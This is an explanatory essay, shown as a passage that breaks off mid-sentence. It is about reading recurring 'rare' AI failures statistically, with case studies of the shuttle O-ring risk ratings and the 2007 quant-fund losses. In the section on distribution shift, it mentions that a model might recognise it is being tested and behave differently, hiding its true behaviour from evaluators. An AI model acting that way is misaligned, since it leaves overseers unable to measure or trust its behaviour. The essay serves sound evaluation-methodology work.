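# What evaluators should conclude when supposedly rare AI failures keep recurring

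## What a "rare" rating claims and what recurrence can show

An AI evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside group runs, usually before release, to find out what an AI system can do and how often it fails. Many evaluations end with a rating, in numbers or words, of how likely a particular failure is. The failure might be a chatbot giving out instructions for a weapon, or a driverless car passing a school bus while children get off. Evaluators often rate such failures as very unlikely, but some happen repeatedly.

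This kind of recurrence may mean that the evaluators were wrong. It may also mean very little, since a failure with a true rate of one in a million will occur about a thousand times a day in a system that answers a billion queries a day. Telling these cases apart requires the rate the evaluators claimed and the exposure, which is the number of occasions (queries, test runs, flights, miles) on which the failure could have happened. It also helps to know how the evaluators got their rating, because each method is prone to different errors.

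### Where ratings come from

The simplest way to support a "rare" rating is to run the system many times and see no failure. If the system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this "rule of three", a tester who has seen no failures in n trials can exclude any rate above 3/n with 95% confidence, since a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Lower rates remain plausible, so after 3,000 clean trials the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. (For a single best guess, Laplace's formula, which treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand, gives 1/(n + 2), or about 1 in 3,000.) Supporting a rating of one in a million by clean trials alone takes about three million of them.

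Tests of language models tend to be much smaller than that. Anthropic's research summary *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployed models that might process billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a million failures a day. That rate would not be the best estimate after 3,000 tests without a failure, but the tests alone could not rule it out.

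The rule also holds only under three conditions. First, the trials have to be independent, and 3,000 rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Second, the chance of failure has to be the same in the tests as in use. In practice, this means that the evaluation distribution (the mix of situations tested) has to match the deployment distribution (the mix met in use). Third, the testers have to recognise the failure when it occurs. If any condition is not met, a tester can still compute 3/n, but it is no longer a limit on the failure rate that users will meet.

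Some evaluators try to compensate for small samples by extrapolating. They measure how the risk of the worst query grows as they test more queries, fit a curve, and extend it to the scale of deployment. Anthropic extrapolated from around 900 queries to 90,000. The resulting rating can be much lower than 3/n would allow, or much higher than the small test suggested. The rating depends on the curve keeping its shape beyond the range the evaluators tested.

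Ratings can also come from expert judgement, when people who know the system estimate the chance of failure as a number or a word. Such a rating isn't based on a count of failures, so no formula can give its margin of error. Almost the only way to check it is to look at how well the same experts have done on similar questions. In *Declare and Justify*, a 2024 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Thiergart wrote that no such track records yet existed for forecasts of AI capabilities.

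The same paper describes a fourth route, an argument from a threat model, which AI developers use for their most serious risks. The evaluators list the ways the system could cause harm. For each one they design proxy tasks, which are simpler tasks the system would have to manage before it could do the dangerous thing. If they cannot get the system to do the proxy tasks, they infer that it is unlikely to have the dangerous capability and that release is safe. The inference fails if the list of threats was incomplete, if the system could cause the harm in a way that does not require the proxy task, or if the evaluators did not bring out the system's full ability.

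Evaluators can be far off on that last point. Barnett and Thiergart's follow-up paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), cites the CyberSecEval 2 test, in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory bug. Researchers on the Naptime project then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around it, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. A danger rating based on the 5% figure would have reflected the original scaffolding's limits rather than the model's.

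### How many failures to expect

The expected count of failures is the rate multiplied by the exposure. At a rate of one in a million per run, 100,000 runs give an expected count of 0.1, and 10 million runs give an expected count of 10. The actual count varies around the expected one. When failures are independent and each is improbable, the Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing exactly k of them:

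P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here λ is the expected count, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1).

Suppose now that a system rated at one in a million per run fails three times in 100,000 runs. The expected count was 0.1, so the chances of zero, one and two failures are 0.904837, 0.090484 and 0.004524. They add up to 0.999845. What remains, 0.000155, is the chance of three or more, or about 1 in 6,500. The same rate gives very different answers as exposure grows:

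| Runs | Expected failures | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 1 in 6,500 |
| 1 million | 1 | about 1 in 12 |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.7% |

So three failures can be strong evidence against a rating or entirely unremarkable, depending on the number of runs. In 10 million runs, seeing no failures at all would suggest that the rating was too pessimistic, because the chance of that is about 1 in 22,000 if the rating is correct. Evaluators would need to see about 20 failures before suspecting that the rating was too low, since the chance of 20 or more is about 1 in 290 if the rating is correct.

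In the 100,000-run case, the best estimate of the failure rate is 30 in a million, thirty times the rating. The usual 95% interval runs from about 6 to 88 in a million. It is wide because there were only three failures, but even its lower end is about six times the rating.

The figure of 1 in 6,500 is the chance of seeing this record if the rating is right, not the chance that the rating is right. Evaluators issue many ratings. Among 6,500 correct ones, each with this much exposure, about one would show three or more failures by luck, and a critic who picks out that one afterwards will make it look much worse than it is. It also matters how probable the same three failures would have been under a rival account. Statisticians call the ratio of the two probabilities the Bayes factor.

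### Five explanations of a recurring failure

Even when the count is clearly too high to be luck, evaluators can't tell from the arithmetic what went wrong. The rate may have been off, the conditions may have changed, or the failures may not have been independent. Sometimes nothing went wrong, and people just forgot to multiply the rate by the exposure. It helps to separate five explanations because they lead to different expectations about the next failures.

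If large exposure explains the recurrence, the rating was right and the system has simply run many times. Further failures should then occur at the rated frequency, in proportion to use, without clustering around any particular condition.

OpenAI's figures on distressed ChatGPT users show how many people a small percentage can represent. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare". ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that the first group came to 560,000 people a week and the second to 1.2 million.

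The user base has grown since. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a figure of more than 900 million weekly users but no new distress rates. In August, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15% from the previous autumn, which by then came to 1.35 million people. In November, *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported 1.2 billion weekly users, a number OpenAI's head of consumer products had given in an interview. If the October 2025 rates still hold, about 840,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million show signs of suicidal planning. User growth alone would have raised the second number by half in about a year.

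Conversations with these people give ChatGPT a chance to fail by answering badly, but they are not failures in themselves, and most of these people would presumably have been in distress without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the model mishandled a conversation with one in every 1,000 of those 1.8 million people. The conditional rate, which counts only the exposure where the triggering condition is present, would be 1 in 1,000. The overall rate, which counts all weekly users, would be 1.5 in a million. Most evaluators would call that overall rate rare, even though it would amount to 1,800 people every week.

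The most direct explanation is that the evaluators tested the right situations but got the failure rate wrong. Further failures will again be scattered and in proportion to use, but there will be more of them than the rating implies, and anyone who repeats the original tests on a larger scale should be able to reproduce them. Small samples make this error easy. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 will get through 3,000 trials without a failure about 74% of the time, and an evaluator who then writes "one in a million" has understated the rate by a factor of a hundred. Weak attempts to draw out a capability, as with the 5% score above, also lead evaluators to underestimate the rate.

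Under distribution shift, the situations met in use differ from those tested. The original tests may have been accurate for the situations they covered, but the failures cluster around a condition that the tests omitted or included too rarely. Repeating the old tests gives the same clean result, while testing under that condition reveals the failures. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a system answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test set, one can expect about 60% on further questions from that set, but people in the real world do not draw their tasks from it.

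The size of the effect depends on how common the condition is. For example, if a condition appears in one query out of 10,000 and makes the system fail once in 100 times, the system fails once in a million queries overall, which matches its rating. For a user whose work always involves the condition, it fails once in 100 queries. If a new group of customers makes the condition 100 times more common, the overall rate rises to one in 10,000 without any change to the model. A rating that was correct when the evaluators made it can therefore be wrong some months later.

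Evaluators sometimes create a gap between testing and use on purpose. OpenAI reported that automated graders judged its updated GPT-5 model compliant in 91% of more than 1,000 suicide and self-harm conversations. The company had selected these conversations for difficulty, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic, where a 9% failure rate would be appalling. Here the test makes the system look worse than it is in use. Barnett and Thiergart raise the more troubling possibility that a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Running more tests of the same recognisable kind would then not help, because none would show how the model behaves when it does not detect a test.

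Failures may also share a common cause, such as a bad software update or a misconfiguration like the one that left Anthropic's models connected to the internet during security tests. Such failures are not independent, so the Poisson formula does not apply to them individually. If failures rated at one in a million come in batches of ten, the expected number in 100,000 runs is still 0.1, or 0.01 batches. The chance of at least one batch, and so of at least three failures, is about 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 6,500 for independent failures at the same average rate. A record that looked like near-proof that the rating was wrong would then be only moderately bad luck.

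If the failures have a common cause, later ones should come in bursts. The failures within a burst should share something, such as a date, a software version, or a test environment, and should stop when somebody removes it. Ten failures from one bug do as much harm as ten failures from ten bugs, but they count as roughly one failure when weighed as evidence against a rating. The evaluators may still be at fault if they had good reason to include the shared cause in their estimate and left it out.

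The last explanation is that the failures occur as often as they always did, but people have changed what they search for or report. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigations team at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. It was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and the company did not see how many disturbing conversations there were. A later rise in recorded cases could therefore come from starting to search for them, from the growing number of users, or both.

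Evaluators can search old logs with the new method to tell whether a failure has become more common or is only being found more often. If only the search has changed, the failure should appear about as often in old logs as in recent ones. The count should jump when the new search begins and then rise in proportion to use. Failures that were already too obvious to miss should not become more frequent.

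A new search method introduces its own errors, which can outnumber the real cases when the event is rare. OpenAI compares its problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Without correction, a ChatGPT detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce a rate of 0.1% from its mistakes alone, which is more than the entire estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI also cautions that its later measurements may not be comparable with its earlier ones, so if its next estimate is twice as high, the first thing to check is the detector.

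### What a rating has to state before anyone can test it

All of this assumes that a rating includes a number, and many don't. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes the high-risk conversations it wants the model to handle better as "uncommon" and "much rarer" than safe ones, but gives no rate for either phrase. Such wording may be fine in an announcement of new safety features, but it is useless as a rating because no record could contradict it.

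Suppose a system fails ten times in 10 million runs after its evaluators called the failure "very unlikely". If they meant one in a million, they were exactly right. If they meant one in a billion, the expected count was 0.01, so ten failures would be practically impossible and they were badly wrong. If they meant one in 1,000, the expected count was 10,000 and they greatly overestimated the risk. If they never said which they meant, they can later choose the most flattering reading, and their critics can choose the least flattering. A stronger adverb doesn't help much. OpenAI used "extremely rare" for a group that made up about one in 670 of its weekly users, but no airline would use the phrase for a one-in-670 chance of crashing.

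A number without a unit of exposure is not much better. OpenAI reports explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of weekly users, and explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent in 0.05% of messages. These percentages have different denominators and count different things, so one can't be substituted for the other. The weekly figure also doesn't determine the yearly one. Among steady users, the share affected over a year would still be 0.15% if the same people showed the signs every week, but about 7.5% if each week's cases were a fresh random draw. To estimate how many people are at risk over a year, a reader needs to know which case is closer to the truth.

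To make a rating testable, evaluators therefore have to define the failure, give a rate per unit of exposure and describe the conditions under which the rate should hold. Ideally, they would also say in advance how many failures would make them withdraw the rating.

Barnett and Thiergart make a similar proposal for AI regulation, though they focus more on assumptions than on rates. They want developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and outside experts to review the justifications. Developers could withhold details that would point malicious actors to new threats. For an existing model, the main assumptions are that evaluators have considered all the relevant threats, that the proxy tasks are a good measure of the dangerous tasks, and that evaluators have found out everything the model can do. Forecasts about future models require further assumptions, including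 that warning signs will appear early enough before a dangerous capability for evaluators to catch them.

This helps anyone studying recurrence because it fixes the claim beforehand. If a developer has declared that its test prompts resemble real use, and failures then keep occurring in a situation absent from the tests, everyone can see which assumption was wrong. Without the declaration, the developer can say afterwards that it never meant the rating to apply to that situation.

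The second part of the proposal is much harder to accept. Barnett and Thiergart think regulation could bar AI development from continuing when the justifications are inadequate, and for high-risk systems they want the assumptions to hold with very high probability. They also argue that many of these assumptions cannot be well justified at present, especially for AI systems that might cause harm on their own initiative rather than at a malicious user's request. Together, these positions would stop much current work. But disagreeing about the halt gives a developer no reason to refuse the declaration, which takes little effort and leaves the tests unchanged.

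Barnett and Thiergart's pessimism about testing also applies to some ratings more than others. They hold that evaluators can establish a lower bound on what a system can do but never an upper bound, since better tools or further training may always bring out more. This seems right for capabilities, as the jump from 5% to 71% illustrates. But evaluators can use the rule of three to put an upper bound on a failure rate under fixed conditions, if they can sample independently from the situations the system really meets and can recognise the failure. A larger sample gives a tighter bound. Evaluators may not be able to afford three million trials, and the situations may change before they finish. These obstacles are serious, but enough money and regular retesting can reduce them, which isn't true of the problem of unknown capabilities.

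## The space shuttle: a 1-in-100,000 rating and two losses

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart just over a minute into the shuttle's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission led by William Rogers investigated the accident, and one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, wrote an appendix on how NASA had estimated the risk. The shuttle is a good first case because NASA's managers had put a number on the risk per flight and its full flight record is known. NASA flew the shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two vehicles with their crews, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*.

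### Two estimates a thousand times apart

Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. If management was right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Launch records gave the engineers' view some support. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had reviewed nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's two boosters, and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, because the count included the first few flights of new designs, which fail more often. He thought careful parts selection and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the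 technology of the time. These rates were per booster, so the rate per shuttle flight would be twice as high.

He based his estimate for the main engines on their record of about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running. Only three of the 16 came in the second half, so the engines were improving, but he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, which makes this 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Other people's estimates varied widely, so "the engineers' figure" is shorthand for a range of opinions. The manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100.

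Management also put the risk of engine failure at 1 in 100,000, and Feynman found no calculation behind its confidence. A NASA safety analysis from February 1985 set the rocket record aside because those rockets had carried no crew. It stated that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The same analysis cited NASA's history of success while rejecting the use of historical failure rates, and it appealed to "engineering judgment", although the engineers themselves judged the risk to be a thousand times higher.

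The shuttle's flight record was too short to support the 1-in-100,000 rating. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss exclude only loss rates above about 1 in 8. NASA would have needed about 300,000 such flights to exclude rates above 1 in 100,000.

### How damage became a safety margin

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The designers did not expect the gas to reach the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one ring, and from early 1984 damage became common. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, follows the response flight by flight. Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated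 erosion still held. NASA treated the difference as a safety margin and kept flying.

Officials were similarly reassured by a flight in January 1985, when erosion went a third of the way to the centre of an O-ring. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut all the way to the centre, so they claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge built to hold three times its expected load, in case the load turns out heavier or the steel weaker than the engineers thought. If the ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and there is no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, and since nobody understood why the damage had stopped at a third, nobody could say that it would stop there next time.

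The mathematics behind the erosion predictions was weak too. Engineers had fitted a curve to scattered data, with some points at twice the fitted value, so erosion could plausibly reach twice the prediction. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly double the supposed maximum of 0.090. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the commission that this maximum applied only if the ring sealed, and this one never had. NASA blamed a leak test that used too little pressure to expose a bad seal, and raised the pressure. It also imposed a formal launch constraint, which Mulloy waived for six flights in a row before *Challenger*'s last.

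NASA gave weight to the safe landing of each of these flights rather than to the O-ring damage. A safe landing is weak evidence about which failure rate is right, because it is about 99% likely at the engineers' rate and almost certain at management's. Damage that the design should have prevented is stronger evidence, because it is much more likely if the designers have misunderstood the joint. A flight that lands safely with burnt O-rings should therefore usually lower confidence in the shuttle. In the commission's view, NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk because they "got away with it last time".

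Managers could also have learned from the near misses when the joint was most dangerous. On the night before the launch, they compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights and found damage on three of 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all four at 63°F or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. *Challenger*'s joints were at 31°F. The overall damage rate, seven flights in 24, obscured the much higher rate in cold weather.

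### What the losses do to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a loss should count against management's figure. In its simplest form, the odds between two hypotheses after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor. Suppose for now that the loss rate is either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100, and that an observer trusts management enough to give odds of 999 to 1 for the lower rate before the first flight.

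The record up to *Challenger* is 24 safe flights followed by a loss. Its probability under each hypothesis is:

- at 1 in 100: 0.99^24 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00786
- at 1 in 100,000: 0.99999^24 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0000100

The first is about 786 times the second, so the Bayes factor is 786 in the engineers' favour. Dividing 999 by 786 leaves odds of about 1.3 to 1 for management. After one accident, the observer's confidence in management's figure has fallen from 99.9% to about 56%.

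Almost all of this evidence comes from the last flight. The loss was 1,000 times more probable at the engineers' rate than at management's. The 24 successes together were only 1.27 times more probable at management's rate, so they were weak support for a very low failure rate.

The whole programme had two losses and 133 safe flights, which gives a Bayes factor of (0.99^133 × 0.01²) / (0.99999^133 × 0.00001²), or about 263,000. The observer who began with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of management's estimate ends with odds of about 263 to 1 in favour of the engineers' estimate.

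The starting odds matter a great deal after one loss. Someone who began at 9 to 1 for management would be at 87 to 1 for the engineers after *Challenger*, while someone who began at 999,999 to 1 would still favour management by about 1,270 to 1, and by nearly 4 to 1 even after *Columbia*. But management's figure had no calculation behind it, so even 999 to 1 was generous, and it is hard to see what could have justified 999,999 to 1.

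The choice of alternative matters as well. Management's rate can be compared with several fixed rates:

| Alternative to 1 in 100,000 | Bayes factor after the first loss | Bayes factor after two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 8,800 |
| 1 in 100 | 786 | 263,000 |
| 1 in 25 | 1,500 | 70,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 798 | 82 |

After *Challenger*, a loss rate of 1 in 10 fit the record as well as 1 in 100 did. The accident was strong evidence that management was wrong, but it did not settle whether the engineers were right or were also too optimistic by a factor of ten. By the end of the programme, a constant rate of 1 in 10 fits badly, because it implies 13 or 14 losses rather than two. The last column is only a rough guide, though, because NASA redesigned parts of the shuttle after each accident, so the rate was not constant.

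An observer could also have started revising the odds before anyone died. Suppose they judged the unexpected erosion ten times more probable if the engineers were right than if management was. The odds for management would have dropped from 999 to 1 to about 100 to 1. The loss of *Challenger* would then have shifted them to about 8 to 1 for the engineers. Applying the factor of ten again for every damaged ring would be a mistake, though, because the rings shared one design and their failures were not independent.

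### Adding the chance that the analysis is wrong

Anyone using a safety rating has to decide how far to trust the analysis behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including that doubt in the estimate itself:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

X is the disaster, A means that the safety argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is flawed. The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report can give only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound, but readers usually take this for P(X), the overall chance of disaster.

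Suppose management's 1 in 100,000 had come from a respectable analysis with a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and that the loss rate would be 1 in 100 if the analysis was flawed. The overall probability of a loss would then be 0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,100. That is eleven times the rating, and 91% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the original calculation would hardly help, because even if the analysts lowered their figure to one in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 10,000.

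The effect is greatest for the most extreme ratings. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), on how courts should treat such numbers, cites a remark by the physicist Michelangelo Mangano that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10^−40. A number that small mainly reflects confidence in the theory. The chance that the theory or its application is wrong must be vastly larger, although this alone doesn't make the collider dangerous.

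Ord and colleagues distinguish between flaws in the background theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Thiokol's 0.090-inch maximum was wrong for a similar reason, because the model assumed that the ring sealed. Both errors were in the model, so more careful arithmetic would not have fixed them.

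A flaw in a safety analysis does not necessarily mean that the true risk is higher. An influential analysis for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven, bounded one kind of disaster at 2 in a billion per year. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument ignored a selection effect, which is that people can only look back on a safe history if their planet has survived. Their corrected bound was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. But when a rating is already close to zero, the true risk can be much further above it than below it.

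The formula is consistent with the update on the odds. A 1% chance of a flaw means prior odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the rating, and the loss of *Challenger* would have shifted them to about 8 to 1 against it.

No such correction can happen if the chance of a flaw is set to zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. An observer certain of the 1-in-100,000 figure would have to regard the loss of *Challenger* as bad luck with a 1-in-4,000 chance. Two losses in 135 flights would have a chance of about one in a million, and the observer would still put the risk of the next flight at 1 in 100,000.

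Analysts can accidentally treat their analysis as certain to be right. If they consider only different settings of one erosion model, all of which assume that the ring seals, they have given zero probability to a ring that doesn't. With more data, they will then find the best setting of a wrong model, which statisticians call misspecified. They can avoid this by reserving some probability for "none of these" and estimating, at least roughly, what the failure rate would be in that case.

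### NASA's later estimates, and the charge of guesswork

NASA later recalculated the risk of the early flights. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relayed a Florida Today report on an internal NASA study that put the chance of a catastrophic accident at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's current risk model and 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk at important points in the programme. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes, and then fell in steps after the accidents. The published figure for the first flight was 1 in 12, a little lower than the internal study's 1 in 9.

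These estimates were made in hindsight and may be somewhat high. At 1 in 9 for nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 15, the shuttle had only about a 7% chance of getting through 24 flights without a loss, as it did. But they suggest that the engineers' 1 in 100 was too optimistic by a factor of about ten, and management's figure by a factor of about ten thousand. John Shannon, then the shuttle programme manager, told Florida Today that there had been "no way to know at the time". That is fair for the exact number, but Ullian's count of rocket failures was enough to show that 1 in 100,000 had no basis.

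One objection to the formula is that both the chance of a flawed argument and the failure rate if there is a flaw are guesses, and these guesses do affect the result. For a rating of 1 in 100,000, a 0.1% chance of a flaw and a 1-in-1,000 failure rate raise the overall estimate only slightly, to about 1 in 91,000. A 10% chance of a flaw and a 1-in-10 failure rate raise it to about 1 in 100.

Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are seldom available, but argue that crude ones are enough to change how people should read a very low rating. They cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny of the top ones. That is weak evidence about rockets, but it makes a flaw rate of one in a million look implausible. They also consider the possibility that their own method is wrong. In their example, the correction raises a one-in-a-billion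 risk to one in a million. A reader who thinks the method is 90% likely to be wrong should still put the risk at about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure. Leaving out the extra term amounts to guessing that it is zero.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to a related objection, that *Challenger*'s engineers had objective probabilities to work with and people assessing AI do not. The paper argues that the difference is one of degree, since the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people have to use rough and contested expert estimates when they cannot avoid a decision. The second point is right, but the paper understates how much evidence the engineers had. Nearly 2,900 flights of similar rockets is a much better starting point than evaluators have for a kind of AI failure that nobody has seen before.

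Past errors can also make the guess less arbitrary. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) compared known risks with those that came to light later. They estimated that the true risk just before *Challenger* was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have found. The ratio was about 3 for early Atlas rockets and about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family. For nuclear reactors it was 4, based on three core meltdowns in about 15,000 reactor-years against a predicted rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years.

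These ratios suggest multiplying a careful rating for a new technology by somewhere between 3 and 10. Doing so would not have fixed management's figure, because the correction assumes that someone has already done a detailed analysis. Even ten times 1 in 100,000 is only 1 in 10,000, still a thousand times below NASA's later estimate.

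## Bank risk models in August 2007: when the shape of the distribution was wrong

NASA's managers had the failure rate wrong. A risk estimate can also be wrong because it assumes the wrong shape for the distribution, and no change to the rate will fix that. The best-known example comes from a banker's remark.

In early August 2007, hedge funds that used statistical models to pick shares lost heavily within a few days. One of them was Goldman Sachs's GEO fund, which had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. Euromoney's *Monday August 13* recounts that on 13 August the bank made a rare unscheduled announcement that it was partnering with outside investors. David Viniar, its chief financial officer, said the bank had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

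Viniar gave no probability and named no distribution in that remark. A standard deviation, written σ (sigma), only measures how widely daily results spread around their average. To convert 25σ into a probability, one has to assume a shape for the distribution, usually the normal distribution, or bell curve.

### Once in 10^135 years

In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated what the remark implies under a normal distribution. A loss of 2σ or more should occur on about one trading day in 44, a loss of 5σ once in about 13,900 years, and a loss of 7σ once in 3.1 billion years. A 25σ loss has a probability of about 3 × 10^−138 on any given day, or once in 1.3 × 10^135 years. Commentators at the time had said once in 100,000 years, which is the expected frequency of a loss of only about 5.4σ.

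If losses on different days are independent, the chance of two such losses on two given days is the square of that number, about 10^−275. The first loss was already enough reason to reject the model, so the second adds little. Dowd and colleagues left investors to decide whether they would prefer unlucky or incompetent managers.

The normal distribution has thin tails, so the probability of a loss falls faster and faster as the loss grows. Going from 2σ to 3σ divides the probability by 17, and going from 6σ to 7σ divides it by nearly 800. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability falls much more slowly. The table compares the normal distribution with a common fat-tailed one, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same standard deviation. The table assumes 250 trading days in a year.

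| Loss of at least | Normal: once in | Fat-tailed: once in |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 44 days | 49 days |
| 3σ | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5σ | 13,900 years | 2.5 years |
| 10σ | 5 × 10^20 years | 19 years |
| 25σ | 1.3 × 10^135 years | 295 years |

Normal and fat-tailed distributions are almost indistinguishable at 2σ, so a risk manager who looks only at ordinary bad days will not notice which one applies. *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets* found this with a widely used risk model that assumed normal returns. On four years of prices for 30 large American shares, fat tails made little difference to the limit that losses should exceed on 5% of days, but the model underestimated the risk of larger, rarer losses.

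The probability of a 25σ day depends on how fat the tails of the loss distribution are. Dowd and colleagues accept that real losses have fat tails but call this irrelevant, because moving the decimal point a hundred places would still leave a negligible probability. In the table, the decimal point moves more than 130 places, and a 25σ day becomes a once-in-three-centuries event, which is unlikely but plausible.

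Fat tails alone do not explain losses "several days in a row". If days were independent, even the fat-tailed distribution would produce 25σ losses on two consecutive days only once in about 22 million years, so the independence assumption must have failed too. A Goldman report quoted in The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007) blamed limited market liquidity and deleveraging, in which funds sell holdings to reduce their borrowing. This gives the losses a common cause, because when one fund sells, it pushes down the prices of shares that similar funds hold, and they may have to sell as well.

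Earlier crashes also usually involved losses on several days in a row. According to *Critical Market Crashes*, only three of the 14 largest falls in the Dow Jones index during the twentieth century lasted one or two days, and nine lasted four days or more. The largest, in October 1987, began with daily losses of 3.8%, 2.4% and 4.6% before the index fell by 22.6% on the fourth day.

The "25" is also somewhat suspect, because σ is itself an estimate, and a bank that underestimates it will count too many sigmas, whatever the shape of the tail. Salmon (2007), in *One Question for David Viniar*, objected that markets had been volatile, but nowhere near that volatile. The finance paper *WARNING* (2010) examined a share-trading strategy that lost about 25% in three days that August. Measured against the strategy's 2006 volatility, this was a 7σ loss, which still has a probability of about one in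 a trillion under a normal distribution.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares this to measuring an object with an unreliable ruler, when a strange result may reveal more about the ruler than the object. Its example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 and whose partners spoke of a 10σ event. Such a loss is about 3 × 10^19 times more probable under the fat-tailed distribution in the table than under the normal one. After seeing it, someone who had put the odds at a billion to one in favor of the normal distribution should have put them at more than 27 billion to one against.

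### Learning within the wrong family

Only someone who had already considered fat tails can make that correction. Suppose an analyst considers only normal distributions, with every possible average and σ, and updates by Bayes' rule as the daily results come in. More data will change the analyst's estimates of the average and σ, but it will never lead the analyst to a fat-tailed distribution.

If none of the candidate distributions is true, updating on more data cannot lead the analyst to the true one. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior (the probabilities after updating) settles on a limited set of candidates. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed for a broad class of models that these are the candidates closest to the truth,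 meaning those with the smallest average value of log(true probability / candidate's probability) over data from the true distribution.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give an approximate formula that shows why there is no warning. After n observations,

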